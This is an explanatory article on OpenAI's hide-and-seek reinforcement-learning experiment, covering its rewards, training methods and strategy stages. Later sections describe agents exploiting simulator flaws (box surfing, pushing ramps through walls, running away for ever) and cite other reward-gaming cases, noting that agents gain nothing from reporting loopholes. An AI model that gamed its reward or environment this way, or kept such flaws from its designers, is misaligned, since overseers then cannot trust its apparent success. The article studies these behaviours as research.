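# Team Tactics in OpenAI's Hide-and-Seek Experiment

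## The game, its rewards and how the agents were trained

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The agents learned through multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared world. The hiders tried to stay out of sight, and the seekers tried to keep at least one hider in view. Over many millions of games, the teams went through as many as six strategies, each of which made the other side's previous strategy fail. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues reported the results in September 2019 in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR published in 2020.

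The result is interesting mainly because nobody programmed the strategies or rewarded the individual steps that led to them. The experiment also bears on the broader claims that rivalry between teams produces cooperation within them and that this kind of training makes agents hostile to their opponents. Both claims depend on details of the setup, especially which agents are rewarded, what they are rewarded for, and what each agent can know when it acts.

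### The arena and the rules

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, so objects behave roughly like solid things. An agent has to drag or push a box to move it, and a box in a doorway keeps others out. In the main version, each episode (one game) has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes and two ramps, in a square play area 18 metres on a side with randomly placed walls. Because the layout and the numbers of agents and boxes vary between episodes, an agent that had only memorised a route would soon fail.

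An agent can move, grab an object or lock one. A grabbed box moves with the agent. A locked object stays fixed in place, and only members of the team that locked it can unlock it. If a hider locks a box in a doorway, it therefore stays there for the rest of the episode unless a hider frees it. If seekers could unlock it too, the box would delay them only briefly. Seekers can lock objects against hiders in the same way, but the hiders have a head start.

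An episode lasts 240 time steps. The first 96, or 40 per cent, are the preparation phase, when the seekers cannot move and the hiders have a head start to run away or rearrange the room. Neither team earns any reward during this phase. In the remaining 144 steps, both teams can move freely and every step counts towards their rewards.

Each agent receives information about objects and other agents only when they are in front of it with nothing in between. The information comes as numbers that describe the state of each object, not as an image. This made the task simpler, because the agents never had to learn to tell a ramp from a wall by its looks. By contrast, *AgentGarten* (2026) includes a version of the game, with one hider and one seeker, in which a pretrained agent works only from rendered images.

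### The reward

In the scored part of the episode, OpenAI gave every hider +1 per step if all the hiders were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Every seeker got the opposite reward. The only other part of the reward was a penalty of 10 for any agent that left the play area.

Suppose the hiders stay hidden for 100 of the 144 scored steps, a seeker can see one of them for the other 44, and nobody leaves the play area. The rewards for the episode then add up as follows.

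| Part of the episode | Steps | Each hider | Each seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| All hiders hidden | 100 | +100 | −100 |
| At least one hider in view | 44 | −44 | +44 |
| Whole episode | 240 | +56 | −56 |

Hiders who stay hidden for *k* of the 144 scored steps each end with *k* − (144 − *k*) = 2*k* − 144 points. They break even at 72 steps and can score at most +144.

All members of a team receive the same reward. If two hiders sit behind a locked box and a third stands in the open where a seeker can see it, all three get −1, the same as if all three were in the open. If any seeker sees a hider, every seeker gets +1, including a teammate stuck behind a wall, and a second sighting adds nothing.

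The game is zero-sum between the teams, except for the boundary penalty. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a zero-sum game as one in which the players' payoffs add up to zero whatever strategies they choose. Hide-and-seek fits this definition if each team counts as a single player with one score, as with the +56 and −56 above. The individual agents' scores would not add up to zero when the teams differ in size, but the teams' interests are just as opposed. The boundary penalty is an exception because a hider who strays outside the play area loses 10 and no seeker gains 10. Within the play area, anything that helps one team hurts the other, so the teams have nothing to bargain over.

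An agent gets no reward for exploring or for touching, moving, locking or building with boxes and ramps. A hider who blocks every entrance to a room gets the same +1 per step as a hider who happens to be standing behind a wall. If the agents learn to use objects, it must be because doing so changes who can see whom, often many steps later.

### How a reward changes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly takes in an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The policy is the trained network that takes in an observation and gives a probability for each available action. An agent in the same situation will therefore sometimes try different actions, and training needs this variation to compare their rewards.

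The agents are trained to increase the expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γ<sup>*t*</sup> *r*<sub>*t*</sub>], where *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward *t* steps from now and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. Baker and colleagues used γ = 0.998. The choice matters a good deal because the hiders do their most useful work before anyone scores. At the start of an episode, the first possible reward is 96 steps away and keeps 0.998<sup>96</sup> of its weight, or about 83 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.99 it would keep 38 per cent, and with 0.95 less than 1 per cent. A perfect 144 steps of hiding is worth about 103 points as seen from the first step, but would be worth about 29 with γ = 0.99.

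A high discount factor makes preparation worth learning. It does not settle which of the many moves in the preparation phase deserve the credit. A hider may have wandered about, bumped into a wall, dragged one box into a corner and another into the doorway, and only the last of these helped. To sort this out, training uses a second network, the value function (also known as the critic), which estimates at each step how much discounted reward is still to come. After each action one can compare the estimate before with the reward received plus the new estimate:

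δ = *r* + γ*V*(next situation) − *V*(present situation)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the value function estimates a hider's future reward at −20 when the doorway is open and +50 when a box fills it. Pushing the box into place then has δ = 0 + 0.998 × 50 + 20, or about +70, even though the reward at that moment is zero. Bumping into the wall has a δ near zero.

The credit for an action, its advantage, is the sum of its own δ and the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step. In hide-and-seek λ was 0.95, so the weights shrink by about 5 per cent per step, and only 0.6 per cent is left after 96 steps. Hardly any credit therefore passes directly from the scored phase to the opening moves. It has to pass through the value function, which must first be trained over a great many episodes to assign a high value to a blocked doorway when the seekers start to move. The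 83 per cent figure makes this possible in principle.

The researchers updated the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, also at OpenAI, presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agents play for a while with the current policy. PPO then makes several passes over the record of that play, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering that of actions with a negative one, and the cycle repeats. The risk is that one update changes the policy too much, since play gathered under the old policy is a poor guide to a very different new one.

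PPO deals with this by clipping. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and *A* its advantage. The algorithm increases the average of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*)

where clip holds ρ between the two limits. The hide-and-seek agents trained with ε = 0.2. If an action had a probability of 10 per cent and turned out well, the formula offers no further gain once the probability has reached 12 per cent. If it turned out badly, the gain stops at 8 per cent. Larger changes need fresh play. Schulman and colleagues compared this with other options on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no restraint on the updates the average was −0.39, worse than random, though a very bad result on one of the seven tasks accounts for the negative sign.

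### One policy, many separate agents

All hiders and seekers share one policy network. Each agent's observation includes its role, so the network can behave differently for hiders and seekers. An agent in either role can in principle use whatever the network has learned about dragging a box.

Each agent runs its own copy of the policy on its own observations, with its own memory that carries over from one step to the next. Two hiders in different corners will act differently because they have seen different things, and neither has access to what the other sees or remembers. Teammates therefore coordinate without a single controller directing them.

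The network must also handle a changing number of boxes and players. It converts each object into a list of numbers, then relates the objects to one another using self-attention, the core operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models. The order of the objects does not affect the result, and the calculation excludes anything the agent cannot currently see.

Unlike the policy, the value function takes in the whole state of the world during training, including objects and agents that are out of sight. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, explains that this is legitimate because the value function plays no part when the agents act, so the policy never comes to depend on information it will lack. This arrangement is usually called centralized training with decentralized execution. In hide-and-seek, the value function can take account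 of a seeker behind a wall when it rates a hider's position, while the hider has to choose its move without knowing that the seeker is there. This matters for any claim about teamwork, because the agents act independently but were trained using information that none of them had.

### Self-play and the autocurriculum

The agents train by self-play, competing against copies of the policy being trained, so their opponents are about as good as they are and improve when they do. Agents would soon learn all they could from a fixed opponent, and an expert would beat beginners so consistently that they would get no useful signal. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) traces self-play through a backgammon program of the 1990s to the systems that mastered Go and chess. Self-play has since spread to language models. The survey *Agentic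 Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method in which a single model sets tasks and then solves them, and another in which a model plants bugs in software and then repairs them.

Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind also coined the term "autocurriculum", which appears in the title of the hide-and-seek paper. It means a sequence of new challenges that learning agents create for one another, with no designer setting the tasks. In their example, a solitary player places black stones on a Go board to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to line the edge of the board with stones, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The board is the same and the rules are hardly longer, so the added difficulty comes from the opponent.

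A challenge, in this sense, is a change in how well an agent's current policy does compared with the alternatives. Suppose the hiders have learned to stay out of sight by running, and the seekers then become good at chasing. Running now earns less, although the rules and the room are the same, so ordinary training pushes the hiders towards whatever now works better. They need no built-in curiosity, because trying to score well is enough to lead them into unfamiliar situations. Leibo and colleagues call this exploration by exploitation, and it offers an explanation for why an agent that earns nothing for touching boxes would learn to do elaborate things with them.

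Self-play is not guaranteed to produce steady improvement. In rock-paper-scissors, each change of strategy creates a new challenge for the opponent, but the players only cycle through the same strategies. Zhang and colleagues note that the simplest kind of self-play, in which agents face only the latest version of themselves, can fall into such cycles whenever strategies beat one another in a ring. In richer games, forgetting can have the same effect. If agents lose the ability to beat an old strategy because nobody uses it any more, that strategy can return and succeed again. Many self-play systems therefore keep earlier policies as additional opponents.

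Opposed rewards and self-play are not enough to produce a long sequence of new tactics. The game must also contain counter-tactics that the players have not yet found. Hide-and-seek in an empty room would probably offer few beyond better running and chasing. Boxes, ramps and locks add many more, including some that OpenAI's researchers did not know were possible in their simulator.

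## Shelters, ramps and locked ramps: the first four strategies

The first four strategies alternate between the two teams. Seekers chase the hiders, hiders shut themselves in behind boxes, seekers climb in over a ramp, and hiders lock the ramps. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* calls these strategies stages and dates them by the number of training episodes. Shelters appear after about 25 million episodes, ramp use after another 75 million, and ramp locking about 10 million after that. Each stage builds on earlier ones, so hiders who lock ramps also build shelters, and a seeker who has climbed into a shelter still has to keep a hider in view.

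### Running and chasing

An untrained policy picks its actions more or less at random, so at first the walls and starting positions largely decide who sees whom. Because the reward is immediate, seekers soon learn to turn towards a hider and follow it. The hiders learn to get out of sight and keep ahead of any seeker following them.

At this stage the hiders use the preparation phase to get away from the seekers and do not deliberately use the boxes. The seekers start moving at step 97, look around until one of them sees a hider, and then chase it. If the hider goes behind a wall, the seeker follows.

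The scoring favours the seekers here because they need only one hider in view. Seekers can also follow hiders anywhere they run, however much the hiders practise.

### Shelters

After about 25 million episodes, or 6 billion time steps, the hiders start building during the preparation phase. They drag boxes together, or up against existing walls, to enclose a space, and lock the boxes in place. If the layout already has a room, a box in each doorway is enough. In the open they need more boxes and more time, and they have only 96 steps before the seekers can interfere.

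All the hiders have to be inside before the last gap closes. They also have to lock the boxes, or the seekers could pull the shelter apart.

Chasing is useless once the hiders have closed and locked a shelter, because the seekers can neither see in nor get in. The hiders can stand still for the remaining 144 steps and collect the full +144. When they relied on running, they had to keep making good moves throughout the scored phase while the seekers tried to catch them. Building a shelter lets them do nearly all the work in the preparation phase, when the seekers can't interfere.

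The hiders probably took so long to discover this because a partly built shelter hides them only from seekers on its closed sides, so the early steps of building earn a weak and unreliable reward. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence about which part of the learning is slow. They used a smaller version of the game with a single room, and started 70 per cent of the training games from situations that had come up in earlier play. Their method favoured situations in which the agents' estimates of future reward were changing quickly or disagreed with one another. During the shelter stage, it mostly picked situations in which the hiders were already inside the room and only had to block the door. The agents went through all four stages with half as much play as ordinary self-play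 needed. Much of the training before the first shelters may therefore be spent reaching positions from which only a short move is needed.

The shelters are still vulnerable from above because they have no roof, and a ramp is high enough to take an agent over the side. The hiders have no reason to do anything about the two ramps until a seeker uses one.

### Ramps

Seekers take another 75 million episodes to find this weakness, three times as many as the hiders needed to build the first shelters. At the end of the preparation phase, a seeker drags a ramp to the shelter. It has to place the ramp's high end against a box or wall, let go, move to the low end and run up. From the top it jumps over the side and lands among the hiders. Every seeker now earns +1 per step, and the locked boxes around the hiders make it hard for them to escape.

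All this uses up scored time. Suppose the hiders stay out of sight until a seeker drops into the shelter and are in view from then on. If the seeker gets in 50 steps after its release, each hider finishes with 2 × 50 − 144 = −44 points. If it needs 100 steps, each hider finishes with +56, and the hiders win the episode even though the seekers' tactic worked. A seeker that gets in late still scores better than one that never gets in, so training can reinforce the tactic, but the reward is small at first.

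The tactic is also hard to find because it takes several steps in the right order, and none of them is rewarded by itself. Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022), in *AutoDIME*, a later OpenAI study of how to choose training environments, explain that agents discover such skills when they move an object in a way that happens to give them an advantage. This is less likely in a larger arena. A seeker that drags a ramp at random will usually leave it somewhere useless or facing the wrong way.

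Ramp use depends on a movable object that stands in the open during the preparation phase. The hiders can therefore get to it first.

### Ramp locking

The hiders take about 10 million episodes to learn a response. In the preparation phase, they drag the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they will build, and lock them there. They then build a shelter as before. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on their own training system, and in *SRL* they describe the same order, in which the hiders lock all the ramps first and then the boxes. Two or three hiders can do some of these jobs at the same time.

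For this defence to work, the hiders must both move the ramps and lock them. If they only moved a ramp, the seekers would have 144 steps in which to drag it back. If they locked a ramp where it stood and then built next to it, the seekers could use it to climb into the shelter. A ramp locked at the edge is too far from the shelter to climb in from, and the seekers cannot unlock it.

The hiders probably adapted so quickly because they already knew how to drag and lock objects and only had to apply those skills to a different one, earlier in the episode. Training still relied on the value function to credit the new moves, and that function received information about the whole arena. When OpenAI's researchers limited it to what each agent could observe, the agents never progressed past ramp use.

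Hiders also got rid of ramps altogether by pushing them through the wall, which was possible only because of a flaw in the simulator (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*).

Seekers can't move locked ramps, but they can still climb them. Any boxes that the hiders don't need for their shelter remain loose. Much later in training, the seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a loose box and rode the box to the shelter.

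### How the researchers identified the stages

Rewards are a poor indicator of which stage the teams have reached. Hiders may score more because they have improved or because the seekers have got worse. The hiders' average score also rises and falls with each new tactic, so the same score can occur in more than one stage.

The researchers instead measured what the agents did with the objects in three separate training runs. They recorded the furthest any box or ramp moved during the preparation phase and over the whole game, and counted how many boxes and ramps were locked at the end of each.

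| Stage | Main change in the measurements |
|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Starting point for comparison |
| Shelter building | More box movement and more locked boxes in the preparation phase |
| Ramp use | More ramp movement over the whole game |
| Ramp locking | More ramp movement and more locked ramps in the preparation phase |

Comparing the preparation phase with the whole game helps show which team moved or locked an object. Seekers cannot move during preparation, so only the hiders can move or lock objects then. If ramps hardly move during preparation but move much further over the whole game, the seekers are probably moving them.

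OpenAI points out that total movement doesn't record direction, so a ramp moved towards the shelter counts the same as one moved towards the edge. Someone had to watch the agents play to know what they were doing. The measurements then show how common the behaviour was and roughly when it spread.

### How long the stages took

The timings in the researchers' main account add up to about 110 million episodes (25 + 75 + 10) before ramp locking appeared. In their separate test of how the scale of training affects its speed, the default model took 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames, to reach the same stage in 34 hours. The researchers do not explain the difference.

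The difference may be a matter of definition. A tactic spreads gradually, so its date depends on whether one means its first regular appearance or the point at which most hiders use it well. In their smaller game, for example, Chen and colleagues counted the last stage as complete only when the hiders' average reward reached 40. Variation between training runs could also account for some of the gap. The gap does not come from the units, since a frame is one time step and 132.3 million episodes of 240 steps make about 31.75 billion frames.

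The order of the stages is the same whichever figure is right, but it is less certain how quickly the hiders learned to lock the ramps. The two figures differ by 22 million episodes, more than twice the 10 million that supposedly separate ramp use from ramp locking. It seems safe to conclude that the hiders took fewer episodes to learn to lock the ramps than the seekers had taken to learn to use them, but the exact ratio doesn't deserve much weight.

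Mei and colleagues reproduced the four stages with the same game settings, network and PPO settings, and reached ramp locking up to five times faster. They also doubled the size of the arena without lengthening the episodes, so the hiders had more ground to search and cover in the same preparation time. With the same computing resources, ramp locking took almost twice as long to appear. The repetition shows that the sequence did not depend on OpenAI's in-house training software, though it is not fully independent because Yi Wu worked on both studies.

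Simulating 31.7 billion steps in 34 hours requires about 260,000 steps per second. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, later ran a version of the game at over 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 31.7 billion steps would take less than five hours, excluding the time needed for learning.

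These large numbers apply to agents that start with no knowledge of boxes, ramps or hiding. In *AgentGarten*, pretrained agents wrote down lessons for their successors after each round, and they were building shelters and using ramps within a handful of games. They already knew in general what a ramp is for, and mainly had to learn to use that knowledge.

### The quadrant world

OpenAI's researchers also trained agents in a simpler arena, the quadrant world. It is 6 metres on a side and has a single room in one corner, with one or two doors to the rest of the arena. The boxes start inside the room, and an episode lasts 80 steps. Agents can lock the boxes but not the ramp, which they can only move.

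The first three stages resemble those of the main game. The hiders run from the seekers, then learn to block the doors with boxes, and the seekers learn to bring the ramp to the wall of the room and climb in. As in the main game, the hiders then need to keep the ramp away from the seekers, but here they cannot lock it, and leaving it at the far edge would gain them only a little time. They drag it into the room during the preparation phase and then block the doors, so the seekers cannot reach it.

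The hiders must act in an even stricter order than in the main game. Once they have blocked the doors, they cannot bring the ramp in without unblocking one, and any hider who goes out to fetch it must be back inside before the doors are blocked.

The two worlds differ in size and layout as well as in the rule about ramps, so comparing them does not isolate the rule's effect. The version that Chen and colleagues used comes closer. It is a quadrant world with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp that agents can lock. There the hiders learned either to take the ramp into the room, as in the original quadrant world, or to push it far from the wall and lock it, as in the main game. In all three versions the hiders have to deal with seekers using the ramp, and the rules determine which solutions will work.

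Chen and colleagues also give the hiders' average reward at each stage. If the preparation phase takes 40 per cent of the episode, as in the main game, there are 48 scored steps, and the rewards convert to time out of sight as follows.

| Stage | Hiders' average reward (approximate) | Steps hidden, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | −20 | 14 |
| Shelter building | 30 | 39 |
| Ramp use | 25 | 36.5 |
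| Ramp defence | 40 | 44 |

The shelter changed the game far more than the ramp did. Ramp use lowered the hiders' reward by only about 5 points, and they were still ahead on average. This is probably because the seekers spent much of the episode getting the ramp into place, and because the hiders began to learn the defence before the seekers had mastered the attack. Still, the small loss was enough to make the hiders change what they did with the ramp.

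In the version with a lockable ramp, the sequence ends here. Chen and colleagues treat the result as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Agents do not always get that far. Kanitscheider and Edwards enlarged the original quadrant world to 9 metres on a side, doubled the episode length to 160 steps and trained two hiders against two seekers. Because results varied a good deal between runs, they ran each method at least eight times. When the boxes and ramp started in random positions, 60 per cent of the runs reached ramp use and only 25 per cent reached the defence of pulling the ramp inside. They then added a second learning program to choose the starting positions, and rewarded it for finding games whose outcome the agents' value function predicted badly. With this program, every run reached both stages.

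## Box surfing and other uses of flaws in the simulator

After the hiders learned to lock the ramps, training continued for about 270 million episodes without a new strategy. OpenAI's researchers had expected ramp locking to be the last stage because it seemed to leave the seekers with no way into a shelter. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to ride boxes to the shelter, which *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* calls box surfing. The tactic works because of a shortcut in how the simulator moves agents. The agents also found other unintended tactics, one of which forced the designers to change the game.

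### How box surfing works

A seeker drags a loose box to one of the ramps that the hiders have locked at the edge of the play area, lets go, walks up the ramp and jumps onto the box. It grabs the box from above and moves, and the box slides across the floor with the seeker on top. When the box reaches the shelter, the seeker jumps in.

The seekers still need the ramp because the boxes are too high to climb without one, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. A seeker on top of a box can also see over walls, so it may spot a hider and earn its team +1 per step before it reaches the shelter.

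The simulator treats each agent as a sphere without legs or wheels, and the move action applies a horizontal force directly to it, whether or not it is touching the ground. This shortcut makes little difference on the floor, where a walking person also gets a forward push from the ground. It matters much more on top of a box. A person who held on to a box and tried to walk it along from above would not move it, because they would push the box backwards exactly as hard as it pushed them forwards, and the two forces would cancel.

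In the simulator, the force *F* on the agent comes from outside the pair, and no opposite force acts on the box. Because a grabbed box moves with the agent, the two accelerate together:

acceleration = (*F* − friction) / (mass of agent + mass of box)

Box surfing needs no new action because it works much like dragging a box along the floor. The seeker still grabs the box and moves, but does so while on top of it.

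The seekers probably took so long to find the tactic because it starts with moving away from the hiders. A seeker has to drag a box to the far edge of the arena, which helps only if it then climbs onto the box and rides back within the 144 scored steps. Even after seekers had learned to surf, box movement during the scored phase increased only slightly, which suggests that many episodes did not include a long ride.

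The researchers found box surfing only because they kept training. After ramp locking, no new strategy appeared for 270 million episodes, or nearly three days of training at the speed of their default model. If they had stopped after 200 million episodes, they would have had no reason to doubt that ramp locking was the last strategy. In *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, Benson reports that Bowen Baker, who led the project, said box surfing was probably what surprised the team most.

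### Locking every box

The hiders respond by locking all the boxes during the preparation phase, before they build. They can still use some of the boxes for the shelter, because a team can unlock objects it has locked. Quanta Magazine dates this sixth stage to 458 million episodes, 70 to 80 million after box surfing appeared. The hiders had needed only about 10 million episodes to learn to lock the ramps.

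Locking the boxes takes more work than locking the ramps. An episode has two ramps but up to nine boxes, and the seekers need only one loose box. A hider that locks five of nine boxes may therefore gain very little, which makes the habit hard to learn gradually. With nine boxes and two ramps, a lone hider has 96 steps to lock 11 objects, or fewer than 9 steps each, including travel between them, and it still has to build a shelter. Three hiders who divide the objects evenly have about 26 steps for each.

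The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes. The researchers think this is because teams of one or two hiders often run out of time. If the three team sizes are equally common, these teams play two thirds of all episodes, so their losses have a large effect on the average.

A defence can be worth learning even if it does not restore the hiders' old score. As an invented example, suppose hiders averaged +40 before box surfing and would average −20 against skilled surfers if they left the boxes loose. If locking the boxes raises this to 0, training reinforces it, even though the hiders are still 40 points below their old average. The average can then fall further as the seekers get better at finding and using any boxes still loose.

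### Running away for ever

Early versions of the game had no boundary. In a collection of 26 cases of unexpected AI behaviour, Dharna and colleagues report that hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. With their head start, they could keep this up until the episode ended and always win.

In a slightly different version from Packt Hub, a technology news site that summarised OpenAI's descriptions of surprising behaviour, the hiders carry a box and learn to do so only in rare cases. The object was probably one of the elongated boxes, which look like pieces of wall. The accounts are also consistent about frequency if few training runs produced the tactic but hiders who had learned it always won. "Always" may be a little too strong, because Dharna and colleagues drew on OpenAI's published account and on their co-author Jeff Clune,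 who had commented on the original paper but did not run the experiment.

To keep agents from leaving the play area, the designers added outer walls and a penalty of 10 for going outside. A hidden hider earns +1 per step wherever it is. If the penalty applies on every step outside, that hider gets −9 per step there and scores better by staying in. A single penalty for leaving would have been too weak, since a hider that stayed out of sight for all 144 scored steps would still have finished with +134.

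The researchers varied the presence of outer walls between episodes, so in some episodes the penalty was probably all that kept the hiders in. Dharna and colleagues suppose instead that it was a backup in case agents got past the walls. Even with the penalty, hiders could carry cover around inside the boundary. In later tests with one agent per team and no walls, hiders still ran away behind boxes and never reached the later stages.

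### Removing ramps and jumping off them

Hiders could force a ramp through the wall and out of the arena by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. OpenAI attributes this to the way MuJoCo handles contact between objects. A physics simulator works in small time steps and typically lets objects overlap slightly before it pushes them apart. A ramp forced into a corner can presumably overlap the wall so far that the simulator pushes it out on the wrong side.

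Removing a ramp from the arena is better for the hiders than locking it, because seekers cannot use a ramp outside the arena to get onto a box, and they risk the penalty if they go after it. Hiders who removed both ramps would also have prevented box surfing without locking any boxes. In the smaller quadrant world, OpenAI also penalised agents for taking objects outside, which would make this tactic less rewarding.

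Seekers also used ramps in an unintended way. In a post reproduced by Tech Monitor, OpenAI said that seekers can launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The move action pushes only horizontally, so the lift must come from the ramp's slope, the collision with the wall, or both. It is unclear how much of that lift a real ramp would provide.

### Gaming the reward and exploiting the environment

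Dharna and colleagues divide this behaviour into two overlapping kinds. In reward gaming, the reward is faulty, and the agent scores well without doing what the designers wanted. In an environment exploit, the reward may be sensible, but a glitch or a missing rule lets the agent earn it in an unintended way.

In one example of reward gaming, OpenAI trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent's boat circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

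Agents trained on battles in the computer game StarCraft II provide an example of each kind. In one version, the agents earned reward for damaging the enemy, including its shields, which grow back. They let the shields recover and attacked them again, prolonging fights they could have won. In another version, the agents ran out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought competently, so their side won without the agents learning anything about fighting.

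A useful test is whether the agents achieved the result that the reward was supposed to measure.

| Case | Was the intended result achieved? | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Circling boat | No, the boat did not finish the race | Reward |
| Attacking shields repeatedly | No, the agents prolonged the fight | Reward |
| Leaving the area of control | Yes, but the built-in program did the fighting | Environment |
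| Running away for ever | Yes, the hiders stayed out of sight | Environment |
| Pushing ramps through the wall | Yes, it helped the hiders stay out of sight | Environment |
| Box surfing | Yes, the seekers saw the hiders | Environment |
| Launching off a ramp | Yes, it helped the seekers see the hiders | Environment |

By this test, all four hide-and-seek cases are environment exploits. The game offered little opportunity for reward gaming because its reward depended directly on who could see whom, and agents could not collect extra points instead of hiding.

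Dharna and colleagues are less sure how to classify endless running. They count it as an environment exploit but say that it could have gone in the other group, because the designers changed both the environment and the reward to stop it. Classifying a behaviour by its fix is awkward, because the same behaviour changes category if the designers choose a different fix. The hiders who ran away really were hidden, however the designers stopped them. The designers had left out a rule about where the game takes place.

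The distinction between a flawed reward and a flawed simulator matters little for some purposes. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat the reward and the training environment as two parts of one task specification, either of which can fail to capture what the designer wants. They argue that even a simulator bug is fundamentally a wrong assumption about the task. OpenAI's shortcut for movement fits this description well. It relied on the assumption that an agent applying a force to itself would be standing on the floor, which held until a seeker got onto a box.

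### Whether box surfing is a flaw or a rule

In its paper, OpenAI counts box surfing as one of the six strategies, but also lists it among the ways agents exploited "small inaccuracies" in the design. In its announcement, which The Sociable reproduces, the company said the agents used tools "to break our simulated physics".

Box surfing can be called a flaw because the designers chose a physics simulator so that the agents would learn to handle objects in ways that make sense in the real world. No person or robot could cross a room by standing on an ordinary box, holding it and pushing on nothing. Dharna and colleagues treat the tactic as a bug and point out that the designers had hoped for strategies a human player might try.

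Box surfing can also be seen as a legitimate move, because MuJoCo correctly calculates the effect of a force that OpenAI designed the environment to apply. By contrast, a ramp passing through a wall is a malfunction, because walls in the simulator are supposed to be solid. Box surfing also works the same way every time, and the rules never prohibited climbing on boxes. The agents had trained only in this environment, so they had no experience to suggest that moving this way was improper. The hiders could counter it with an ordinary move, and the game continued.

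Krakovna and colleagues suggest why both views persist. People who want to know whether a learning algorithm can find good solutions should welcome a loophole as evidence that it can, while those who want the agent to do a particular job should worry about it. They also say there is no objective way to tell a brilliant unexpected solution from an undesirable one, because the difference depends on whether the task was specified correctly.

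Which description of box surfing is better therefore depends on the claim it is meant to support. As evidence that competition can lead agents to a long and unobvious plan, box surfing is as good as ramp use, and arguably better because it took more steps. But it is poor evidence for OpenAI's further claim that this kind of training produces physically grounded behaviour. Effectively, only the first four stages support that claim, since stage 5 would fail with real boxes and stage 6 is a defence against stage 5.

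### Which loopholes the other team can close

Because the two teams' interests are opposed, training rewards the losing team for any behaviour that makes a loophole less useful. The hiders learned to lock the boxes this way, without any help from the designers. But the simulator still lets the force work off the ground, so a seeker can surf whenever the hiders leave a box loose.

A team also needs the means to respond. Endless running hurt the seekers badly, but they could do nothing about hiders who had a head start of 96 steps and unlimited space, so the designers had to step in. Seekers also cannot stop hiders from pushing out the ramps during the preparation phase, because they cannot move until it ends.

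Another case in the collection by Dharna and colleagues shows the same limit. PAIRED is a training method in which one program sets tasks for two agents. The program and the first agent are both rewarded more when the first agent outscores the second. In a robotics test, the program seemed to distinguish between the agents, and it pushed the second one around much harder. This hurt the second agent, which could not influence the tasks.

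The team that benefits from a loophole has no reason to close it, and neither team has a reason to report it to the designers, since agents earn nothing for doing so. The scores do not reveal it either, because hiders earn more whether they push ramps through a wall or build better shelters. In the StarCraft case, Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going as planned. The researchers had to watch the agents to discover that they were leaving the area of control.

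A successful defence can make a flaw harder to find. Once three hiders reliably lock every box, the seekers have nothing to surf on. Someone who watched only those games might wrongly conclude that agents in this simulator cannot ride boxes.

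## What kept new strategies coming, and what stopped them

Each new tactic in hide-and-seek gave the other side something new to learn. Leibo and colleagues offer a theory of why this happens and when it stops. OpenAI's own tests suggest that the sequence of tactics depended on walls, the scale of training and the information available to the value function, as well as on having opposing teams.

### How one tactic changes the best reply

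A best reply is the strategy that earns a player the most reward against the opponents' current strategy. The table below uses invented numbers to show how best replies could lead play through the first four stages. It gives the hiders' average reward, and the seekers' reward is the same number with the opposite sign.

| | Seekers only chase | Seekers also bring ramps |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run | −20 | −20 |
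| Hiders build a shelter | +100 | +20 |
| Hiders lock the ramps, then build | +90 | +90 |

If the seekers only chase, the hiders do best to build a shelter. Once they do, the seekers can raise their reward from −100 to −20 by bringing ramps. The hiders' best reply is to lock the ramps, which raises their reward from +20 to +90. The seekers then get −90 whichever column they choose, so they can only improve with a strategy that is not in the table, such as box surfing.

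Leibo and colleagues distinguish between choosing a strategy and learning to carry it out. Bringing a ramp became the seekers' best response as soon as shelters were common, but the seekers needed another 75 million episodes to learn the right sequence of movements. So when one side changes strategy, the other can take a long time to learn how to respond.

A change of strategy by one side can also free the other from a local optimum, which is a policy that any small change makes worse. While running away works well, a hider that stops to drag a box probably loses points, so training discourages dragging boxes. Once the seekers chase well, even a clumsy attempt to use a box may score better than running.

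### Challenges from outside and inside a team

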